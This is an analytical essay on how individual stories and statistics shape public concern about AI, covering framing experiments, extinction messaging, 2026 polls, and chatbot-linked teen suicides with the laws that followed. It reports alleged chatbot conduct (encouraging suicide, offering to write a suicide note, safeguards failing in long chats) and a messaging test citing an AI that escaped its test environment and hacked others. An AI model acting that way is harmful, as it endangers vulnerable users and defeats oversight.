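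Fear may explain less of the difference than Sunstein supposed. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov argued in *Valuing Money and Things* (2010) that people can easily multiply $20 by a probability but cannot do the same with an outcome that has no price. They found that people also paid little attention to probability when the outcome was neither emotional nor a sum of money. Under either explanation, a warning that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction may not alarm people ten times as much as a warning of 1%. But people in the experiment each priced a small, private harm, without the advisers and written estimates available to a regulator.

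People can neglect the size of a harm as well as its probability. In the best-known experiment on scope insensitivity, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked Americans how much their households would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in waste-oil ponds. Different groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died each year. On average, they offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

Exxon funded this research while it faced claims over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on environmental damage. Critics noted that the survey described the three death tolls as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, which may have made them all seem minor. Carson reviewed similar surveys in 1997 and found that in most of them, people offered more money for larger benefits. So people do not always ignore numbers, but their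 concern can grow far more slowly than the numbers do.

Each household in the bird survey saw only one number, like a reader of a news report with a single death toll. A minister choosing between two programs would see 2,000 and 200,000 side by side and find it hard to overlook the difference, but may still respond to voters who have each read about only one of the numbers.

### Victims, villains and heroes

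Communication researchers distinguish three roles in stories. The victim suffers from a problem, the villain causes it, and the hero fixes it. Accounts of deaths linked to chatbots usually have a victim and often treat a company as the villain, whereas a story about a correct diagnosis may make the chatbot the hero.

In *Narrative Risk Communication as a Lingua Franca for Environmental Hazard Preparation*, Raile, Shanahan and colleagues compared hero and victim roles in flood warnings. They mailed questionnaires in 2019 to every home near the Yellowstone River in Montana and analyzed 1,938 replies. Some homeowners read standard scientific language about floods. Others also read wording that described them as heroes who prepare for a flood or as victims who suffer from one. Hero wording raised positive feelings by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.13 for victim wording. Victim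 wording did not make people feel more afraid or upset, and it slightly lowered their estimate of their own risk.

No message directly changed what homeowners intended to do about floods. The researchers still recommend hero language because homeowners with more positive feelings had stronger intentions to prepare. The effect of hero wording through these feelings was tiny, about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. That estimate also depends partly on a correlation. The researchers assigned the messages at random but not the feelings, and homeowners who already meant to prepare may have found any message more inspiring.

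Readers of a story about AI are seldom its hero or its victim. An experiment about Australian fruit bats is closer to that situation, because its characters were the bats and the people living near them. Guenther and Shanahan, in *Communicating risk in human-wildlife interactions*, showed 3,200 adults a mock Facebook post that cast bats as villains that harm people, cast them as victims of people, or only gave information. Some versions included a photograph. The villain story influenced opinions about policy the most, through readers' feelings and perceived risk. The worse people felt after reading, the more harmful they thought bats were and the more likely they thought bats were to affect them within a year. Those beliefs were associated with more support for moving bats out of towns and less support for protecting them.

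The victim story also made people feel worse, and sympathy for bats could have reduced support for protecting them through that worse feeling. This odd implication may come from the measurements, which combined all feelings into one score from positive to negative. Someone who is sad for the bats and someone who is disgusted by them could get the same score. Distinguishing between negative feelings also matters for a story about a grieving family, since sadness about the death and anger at a company may lead readers to want different things.

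Reactions also depended on people's prior attitudes toward bats. Those who already liked bats reacted very differently from post to post, while those who disliked them reacted negatively to nearly all of the stories and photographs. Reporting only the average reaction can therefore obscure how a story affects each side in a dispute. A strength of the study is that the posts appeared during a real public argument about bats. However, it measured support for policies immediately after a single post, so it does not show whether that support lasted or changed a decision.

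Few experiments measure what people later do. In *Visual policy narrative messaging improves COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, Shanahan, DeLeo and colleagues (2023) showed each of 3,900 Americans one of four graphics in early 2021. Three asked people to protect themselves, their circle or their community by getting vaccinated, and the fourth simply told them to get the vaccine. Eight weeks later, the researchers asked 2,268 of the participants whether they had been vaccinated.

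Despite the paper's title, the three messages with characters did no better on average than the plain instruction. The claim that they worked depends on an indirect path through people's feelings and motivation. Messages about protecting others led to more vaccination than the one about protecting oneself, so the choice of potential victim did matter. Among conservatives, the researchers estimated that 51% of those asked to protect their circle would get vaccinated, compared with 33% of those asked to protect themselves and 46% of those who saw the plain instruction. The study is better evidence about behavior than any survey of intentions, but vaccination is a personal choice, and support for a law that binds everyone may respond differently.

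### Arguing from the audience's values

Moral framing means presenting an issue in terms of a particular moral value, such as care, fairness, liberty or loyalty. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer have studied arguments for a policy that appeal to its opponents' values. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they had people read environmental messages about either the harm done to nature or the need to keep it pure. Purity tends to matter more to conservatives than to liberals, and after the purity message, the difference between the two groups' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

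People seldom appeal to their opponents' moral values unprompted. For *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives. Only 9% appealed to values that conservatives tend to emphasize. When conservatives wrote to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, 8% appealed to more liberal values.

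Feinberg and Willer then tested arguments that matched the audience's moral values. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Liberals supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help poor people and minorities overcome inequality.

Later tests have had mixed results. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023), in *Moral Reframing Increases Support for Economically Progressive Candidates*, ran two experiments with 4,138 people in total. Conservatives were more supportive of an imaginary presidential candidate with left-wing economic policies when the candidate justified those policies in terms of patriotism, family and tradition instead of equality. Moderates also preferred this version, which a simple theory of matching arguments to values would not predict.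 Bernauer and McGrath (2016) found that new justifications for climate policy, including health and a better society, did little to raise support for it. They didn't match the justifications to each reader's values, but their result shows that changing the justification often isn't enough.

These experiments show that the reasons given for a policy can change how many people support it. A campaign might gain less support than the experiments found, because participants usually read one argument without a reply from the other side. A real audience may also doubt a speaker who appeals to values they have never seemed to hold. And a moral frame can win support without teaching the audience anything about a policy's effects. A person might come to support strict rules on AI out of loyalty to their country, or oppose them out of love of liberty, without changing their estimate of how many people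 AI will harm.

### Memory for stories and statistics

Most of the experiments above measured opinions within minutes, but people may vote or answer a consultation long after they read something. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested how quickly stories and statistics lose their influence. Participants saw a statistic about many reviews for some products and a story describing one reviewer's experience for others. They estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each product would be positive, first immediately and again a day later.

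The statistics' average effect on people's estimates fell by 73% over a day, while the stories' effect fell by 32%. If a statistic and a story had each moved an estimate by 10 percentage points at first, about 2.7 points of the statistic's effect would remain the next day, compared with 6.8 points of the story's. A statistic could therefore influence people more than a story at first but less a day later.

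The researchers attribute much of the gap to how memory retrieves information. A question about a product reminds people of a story with similar details, but a number has few distinctive details and is easy to lose among other information about similar products. This explanation doesn't require strong emotion, and the stories were only about things like restaurants and video games. So a story about AI may stay in readers' memory even when it doesn't make them especially sad or hopeful.

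The experiment shows that people can overweight one case simply because they have forgotten the better evidence. It doesn't show how large the gap is after a year of news coverage, when people have seen both the stories and the statistics many times. Legislators can also look a number up again before they vote. Most of the public won't do that, so if a newspaper prints the base rate once, next to a memorable death or rescue, many readers may remember only the story by the next day.

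## Experiments with messages about AI

Since about 2024, several teams have tested how people respond to messages about AI. Most of the experiments used warnings, and only one directly compared a single victim of AI with a statistic about many victims.

### One victim or a statistic

Tabi Ward led that comparison as an honours project and posted it in 2024. Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about AI harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another with statistics on the scale of the problem. The team recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, who each rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

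Concern rose after every story, and slightly more after the single-victim versions. People who read statistics ended up 0.06 points less concerned on average than people who read about one victim (b = −0.06, p = .016). A gap of that size would appear if reading about one victim led one reader in seventeen to answer a single point higher and didn't change the other sixteen readers' answers.

The p-value and the number of participants imply a correlation of about 0.06 between the kind of victim and concern. That is almost the same as Lee and Feeley's uncorrected average for giving. Ward's result is therefore plausible, but it comes from one experiment, and the effect is too small to explain why some stories about AI cause public outrage.

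Ward's team attributed the difference to vividness, using a *mediation analysis*. They estimated how much the single-victim version raised vividness ratings, and how much more concerned people were when they found a story more vivid, among those who read the same version. The product of these two estimates, 0.04 of the 0.06 points, is the part of the effect that may have come through vividness. The remaining 0.02 was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the team concluded that vividness fully explained the effect.

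This conclusion is too strong. The remaining 0.02 had a standard error of 0.03, so the true figure could be zero or as large as the whole effect. As with feelings in the Montana flood study, the researchers could not assign vividness ratings at random, so growing worry may have made a story seem more vivid. A mediation analysis can show that an explanation fits the data, but to show that vividness causes concern, researchers would need to vary vividness while keeping everything else about the victim the same.

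The study's online summary also contradicts itself about vividness. Readers found the single-victim stories more vivid according to the text, but less vivid according to a figure caption. The caption is probably wrong, because the mediation result has the sign one would expect if single victims were more vivid and vividness increased concern. The text and caption also use different number codes for the two versions, so somebody may have mixed up the labels. Anyone who wants to rely on this result should first check the public data.

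The most compelling story was a fictional one about a single victim of a nerve agent that AI had helped to design. The other stories drew on news reports. Readers may have found the fictional story more compelling because nerve agents are frightening, rather than because the victim was invented.

### Warnings of catastrophe and concern about present harms

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group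 read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. This result did not recur in the third and largest experiment. People still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

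These results are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. They are weaker evidence about parliaments and newspapers, which have limited time and space. A participant can rate two risks highly on the same questionnaire, but a committee that spends its session on extinction may have to postpone a bill about biased hiring software.

A longer warning can also change opinions within one sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterward, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The data on society were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they had not. For safety testing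 the ratio was about 37, but the questions on that subject were different before and after reading, which may account for some of the change.

The same readers did not clearly become more worried that humans would lose control of AI. This is surprising, because the packet they read compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. But the experiment had only 97 people, so it could easily have missed a modest change.

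Another 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, either with humanlike wording, such as references to how systems "think", or without it. The wording made little or no difference to most of their opinions. Hou and colleagues concluded that readers may respond more to the information in a text about AI than to its style. They cautioned that small effects could still build up over years of exposure.

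### Articles for and against AI

In a May 2024 experiment, published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers showed some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits and others a similar article on its risks. Both articles covered subjects such as health care, jobs, public safety and education. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

| Question, answered on a seven-point scale | Change after the benefits article | Change after the risks article |
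|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Should AI development continue? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Is federal regulation important? | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

The risks article changed opinions about AI two to three times as much as the benefits article. It also slightly reduced trust in science to solve problems. The journal article gives identical figures for the second and third questions, which may be a copying error, but the other results show the same imbalance.

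In the earlier experiments on skin cancer screening and on AI's energy use, negative messages also affected some judgments more than positive ones did. But the *Science Communication* experiment had only one article on each side, and a different article about benefits might have been more persuasive. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skip, so it may have kept more impatient participants. This is a bigger problem for comparisons with the control group than for the comparison between the two articles.

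The length of a message probably matters too. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues tested single sentences for and against AI, shown with pictures. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no message, 59% after a positive one and 55% after a negative one.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger ran two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read a news-style article about AI that emphasized either risk or progress, and those who read about progress trusted AI more. The experiments were for a journal issue that Taddicken, Greussing and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Exploring the Impact of Generative AI on Public Engagement and Information Dynamics*.

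In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, frightening messages about AI catastrophe raised perceived risk the most, but hopeful messages raised support for regulation the most and made people more confident that it would work. A campaigner who measures only perceived risk could therefore choose a message that builds less support for regulation.

Researchers have tested warnings about AI more often, and in more forms, than messages about its benefits. Ward's stories were all about harm, while Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines about benefits mainly as a comparison. Experiments that included both kinds of message tested them about equally rigorously, since the same researchers assigned people at random and asked them the same questions. No published experiment appears to compare one patient saved by AI with a statistic about many patients. Nor does anyone seem to have matched arguments about AI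 to readers' moral values, as Feinberg and Willer did for other issues. Companies may test such appeals privately, so some may know how well they work.

### Whether extinction is the wrong message

Campaigners for AI regulation disagree about whether to talk to the public about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that people are easier to mobilize over harms closer to their own lives, such as losing a job or a chatbot endangering a child. It points out that people avoid reminders of death, and that they underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts of rapidly improving AI seem unrealistic. People also engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own experience.

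They do not argue that extinction is unlikely. They hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead governments to require safety tests and independent audits, and that these rules will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that governments might stop at shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots.

In October 2025, they tested their argument by showing 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last. One of the weakest messages was a one-sentence, first-person story about an AI therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real. A personal voice evidently does not make a message compelling by itself,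 although a sentence from an anonymous speaker is very different from a news report about a grieving family.

The team has an interest in the result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, and another member works for the campaign agency Blue State. Campaigners have good reason to find out which messages work, but this paper also argues for the kind of campaign they run.

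The test has two important limits. Participants had to reject some messages to choose others, so one theme would have come last even if all six were persuasive. They also judged what would make them act, and people are often wrong about that. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

Later research from Britain partly supports them. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur who shares their view, describes a randomized trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026. After 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, the Lab scored how willing they were to act on each. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of action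 than a stated preference, but the total does not show which harm persuaded people to sign.

Messages about jobs did much worse in this trial than in the American test, which had no environmental messages. A theme's ranking therefore depends on the country and the other options. It also depends on the question asked. In Travis M.'s *Study Report*, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 AI issues in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were the top three concerns, and job losses came fourth.

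One objection to Trippenbach's argument is that warnings of extinction do change minds, as the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger change among 89 people who attended a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. But the attendees had chosen to come to an event about AI risk, and the study had no comparison group, so the result is a poor guide to how the public would react.

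The public doesn't dismiss the risk of extinction either. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies in the United States and China in which people considered preventing human extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, was 5%. People can hold these views and still find a message about jobs a better reason to sign a petition.

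Campaigners may be able to combine the two kinds of message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which people recorded their reactions to messages about AI risk. Engagious, a messaging firm, found that one sequence appealed to both liberals and conservatives. It began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to an AI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups can identify promising messages, but they cannot show how many people a message would persuade.

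The best message also depends on the audience. According to the same forum post, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A legislator who meets a campaigner in person has more time to follow an unfamiliar argument than a survey respondent who reads one sentence.

### A catastrophe that has no victims yet

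Nobody has died in an AI takeover, so advocates who warn of one have no photograph or grieving family to show. They can invent a victim, as Ward's team did with the nerve agent. Such a victim can be single and vivid but is not identified. The story can help readers understand what the danger would mean for someone, but not how likely it is.

Advocates can also put the reader in the story, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the reader too. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write about their own lives under different government policies. They tested it on cuts to science funding with 1,007 people and on satellite security with 894. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same topic, writing with the system made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from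 the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

This technique might also make an AI catastrophe feel closer, but nobody in these experiments wrote about one. Those who want faster AI development could presumably use the system too, to help people imagine dying of a disease that AI would have cured.

A personal connection does not always make a message more effective. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment in which American parents read letters about climate change written as if from the future. A letter that seemed to come from the parent's own child had no meaningful advantage over one from an unspecified future person. Advocates who ask parents to imagine their children in an AI catastrophe may find the same.

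Besides persuading people, stories about the future can help them think of more possible harms. For *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers asked people what harm medical AI might do and sorted the answers into 17 categories. People who had not read a story mostly mentioned worse health, loss of services and breaches of privacy. Their answers were about as varied as if spread evenly over 5 categories, compared with between 7 and 8 for people who read stories and 13 for those who also discussed them. Some less obvious harms, such as damage to politics and culture, came up only in the discussion group. A longer list of possible harms can help a regulator decide what to investigate, though it doesn't show which are likely.

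Advocates of faster AI development cannot name the people it would save either, because nobody knows which patients would live if the work went faster. But they can point to patients who are ill today with diseases that AI might help to cure. People who warn of extinction have no equivalent group, unless they count everyone alive.

### Public opinion in 2026

Most Americans are already worried about AI before they take part in any experiment. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 56% of 1,007 likely voters polled in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about AI. The institute advocates regulation, but its result is close to the 52% Pew found among all adults that month.

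The poll also found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. People agree more readily when a question mentions no drawbacks. When the institute made people choose between oversight and an alternative, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on how it framed the choice. Some of that range reflects real differences between the policies offered, but it is still a reason not to treat any single percentage as the public's settled view.

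*More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) presents a British survey in which only 30% of men and 18% of women thought AI was positive for humanity. The data centers that AI needs are also unpopular. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, 49% opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them. Among respondents with jobs, 41% were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

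The single victim in Ward's experiment had an extra effect of only 0.06 points on average, which could hardly explain why a majority is worried about AI. The effect of the *Science Communication* article on risks was much larger, at 0.67 to 0.80 points, but the researchers measured it immediately after people had read only one side.

Advocates of faster development face a harder task because they have to change the majority's mind, and their kind of message had less effect in the most direct comparison. They may have an opportunity because opinion about AI is not yet firmly divided by party. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, noted at the outset that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. Travis M. likewise found no reliable link between Americans' political views and their overall concern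 about AI.

Worry about AI may also have little influence on how people vote. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. A year later, 74% of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute poll expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without putting AI above the cost of living when they choose a candidate.

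## Deaths linked to chatbots: what individual cases show and what they changed

In the experiments, a story about one victim raised readers' concern about AI barely more than a statistic did. Legislators may respond differently. Two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and California has named a law after one of them. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and no court has decided what part a chatbot played in either death. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.)

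### Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine

Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users create AI characters and chat with them. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supported the company with money and infrastructure. Harrison Dupré reports in *Mother of Teen Who Died By Suicide After Interacting with Chatbots* that Garcia alleges the chatbots drew her son into romantic and explicit conversations, and that the relationship led to a ten-month breakdown.

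In the chat records from the end of his life, he told a character that he wanted to "come home" to it, and it encouraged him to do so. But when he had mentioned suicide openly earlier, the character told him not to hurt himself, the New York Times reported in 2024. One plausible reading is that the system detected explicit mentions of suicide but missed a euphemism that also fitted the romantic role-play.

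Character.AI announced new safety features and argued in court that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. A federal judge let the case go ahead in May 2025. That November, the company stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it settled with several families, including Setzer's, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). The settlement ended the case before a jury could decide Garcia's claims.

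Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. NPR reports that ChatGPT offered to help write his suicide note. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

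OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the family had quoted the conversations selectively. Both sides' counts could be correct, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still write something dangerous in another message.

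The Raines' suit is now part of a much larger group. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI at the end of January 2026. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that there were about two dozen by July and that lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. Swift thinks the litigation could last for years.

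In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, mainly accusing the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That claim doesn't depend on any one death, so a state can try to show that OpenAI misled parents in general, whereas the Raines must connect the product to what happened to their son.

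### How the cases reached legislatures

Garcia began campaigning before the Raines did. In 2025 Congress was considering a clause in President Trump's "Big, Beautiful Bill" that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Garcia wrote to Senator Ashley Moody of Florida that she wanted to ensure "no other parent has to endure what I have suffered". That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

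She also campaigned for SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's lead author, she held a press conference with him and testified at several hearings. After the Raines filed their suit, Padilla wrote to every member of the state legislature about their son. The Raines and Garcia testified to a US Senate committee in September 2025.

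Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarizes the main requirements of SB 243. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell minors they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and keep sexually explicit material from them.

A stricter law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", followed on September 10, 2026. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. Padilla's office said Raine had died "after coaching by ChatGPT", which states as fact the central allegation in an undecided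 lawsuit.

On April 30, 2026, the US Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 to approve the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions (chatbots designed to imitate human relationships) for minors. Parents watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026). Medill reports that Hawley, the bill's sponsor, told the committee "This has got to stop" after sharing testimonials from the families.

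| Measure | Main effect on chatbots | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (federal) | Would have blocked state AI laws | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| SB 243 (California) | Suicide procedures, reminders for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| AB 1064 (California) | Would have barred minors from chatbots not shown to be safe | Governor vetoed it in October 2025 |
| SB 1119, "Adam's Law" (California) | Time limits for minors, alerts to parents | Governor signed it in September 2026 |
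| GUARD Act (federal) | Ban on AI companions for minors | Passed committee, awaiting the full Senate |
| CHATBOT Act (federal) | Family accounts that parents control | Passed committee, awaiting the full Senate |
| KIDS Act (federal) | Rules for chatbots that talk to minors, among other measures | Passed the House in June 2026, awaiting the Senate |

All three federal bills are far from certain to become law. The House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117 but left out a disputed "duty of care", which makes its prospects in the Senate unclear, according to EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026). IAPP described long-standing disagreements between and within the parties, with time to legislate running out. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

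### Whether the cases caused the laws

Padilla and a colleague introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months before Raine died, so his death cannot have prompted the bill. Setzer's death might have, since Garcia had sued Character.AI in October 2024. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* dates the rise in public attention to the months after Raine died. But those months also brought news of internal Meta documents that reportedly showed the company's chatbot having "romantic" and "sensual" conversations with children, so the effects of the two stories are hard to separate.

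The families also joined an existing movement. The Teamsters union and many child-safety groups opposed the federal moratorium, and polling found that most Americans did too. Parents and state officials had spent years attacking social media companies over harm to children. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle a 2023 suit by states, and the attorneys general who sued OpenAI two months later made many of the same accusations.

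The Raines' and Garcia's stories may still have brought in new allies. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) reported in late September that the number of organizations supporting AB 1064 had more than doubled in two weeks, to nearly 70. The Raines and Garcia had testified in the Senate during those two weeks. But the bill was on the governor's desk by then, and campaigners usually collect endorsements before a deadline.

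Newsom's decisions that October are better evidence, because he made both with the same deaths in mind. He signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 hours later, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). The vetoed bill would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure their bots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. The deaths were evidently not enough to persuade him to sign the stricter bill. Tech Policy Press reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, accused him of siding with "Big Tech" over bereaved families. The industry group TechNet, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked him.

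OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed an earlier bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored. In January 2026 the two organizations merged their competing ballot measures on children's AI safety, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. OpenAI later supported Adam's Law, which the legislature passed. Gizmodo reports that late amendments narrowed when families could sue, though it could not establish whether OpenAI had asked for that change.

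NPR found a similar pattern in other states. Technology companies had helped write many chatbot bills, and some that became law in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. In Congress, the parents asked senators not to choose weaker proposals over the GUARD Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* announced that the committee had unanimously approved a narrower bill that OpenAI supports. The deaths therefore seem to better explain why legislatures took up chatbots than what the laws require.

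The effect on the companies is easier to trace. OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and introduced parental controls within about a month. Companies sometimes plan such changes before a lawsuit, but given the timing, the case probably at least sped them up.

Setzer and Raine were minors, and most of these measures protect minors, but some of the other cases involve adults. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, who died at 36, sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged him toward mass violence before his suicide. Google replied that AI models "are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. A ban on companion chatbots for minors would not have covered him. If legislators started from the number of people at risk instead of the most sympathetic victims, they would have to consider adults too.

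Critics of the new laws accept that some chatbots have harmed children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, warns against "moral panic", and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Civil liberties groups say the GUARD Act is worded too broadly, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*. These critics and the families disagree largely about whether the legislation is an appropriate response to the harm, which a single death cannot establish.

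### What one case can prove

Investigators can establish a surprising amount from a chatbot case because the product keeps a written record of what it did. They may have thousands of timestamped messages, whereas investigators of other deaths often have to reconstruct a victim's last months from what people remember.

One authenticated conversation can show that a safeguard failed and how. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew. Anyone can look for that weakness in the full transcript of a long conversation, but no one could have found it in death statistics.

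A lawsuit can also uncover what a company knew. The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it the same way for conversations about self-harm. Internal documents could confirm this. The 377 flagged messages matter for the same reason, because they suggest that one part of the system detected the danger while another continued the conversation.

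The record is much less informative about whether the chatbot caused the death, because it contains what the chatbot wrote but not what would have happened without it. OpenAI's point about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant here, since he might have died even without ChatGPT. It is a weaker defense of the design, because the safeguards exist to protect people who already think about suicide.

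Without a base rate, nobody can tell whether Bauer-Kahan was right to say in April 2026 that Raine's death "is not an edge case; it is a warning" (Office of Assemblymember Wicks, 2026). A supporter of the GUARD Act went further and spoke of a "rapidly-growing body count" (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). The number of known cases has grown, but it would also grow if chatbots stayed equally dangerous while more people used them, or if publicity led more families to search a phone and call a lawyer.

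### How many users would die by suicide anyway

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. With a world population of about 7.9 billion, that is 9.2 deaths for every 100,000 people. More than a billion people now use AI. If a billion chatbot users had the same suicide rate as everyone else, and chatbots had no effect on it, the expected number of deaths each year would be

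1,000,000,000 × 9.2 / 100,000 = 92,000.

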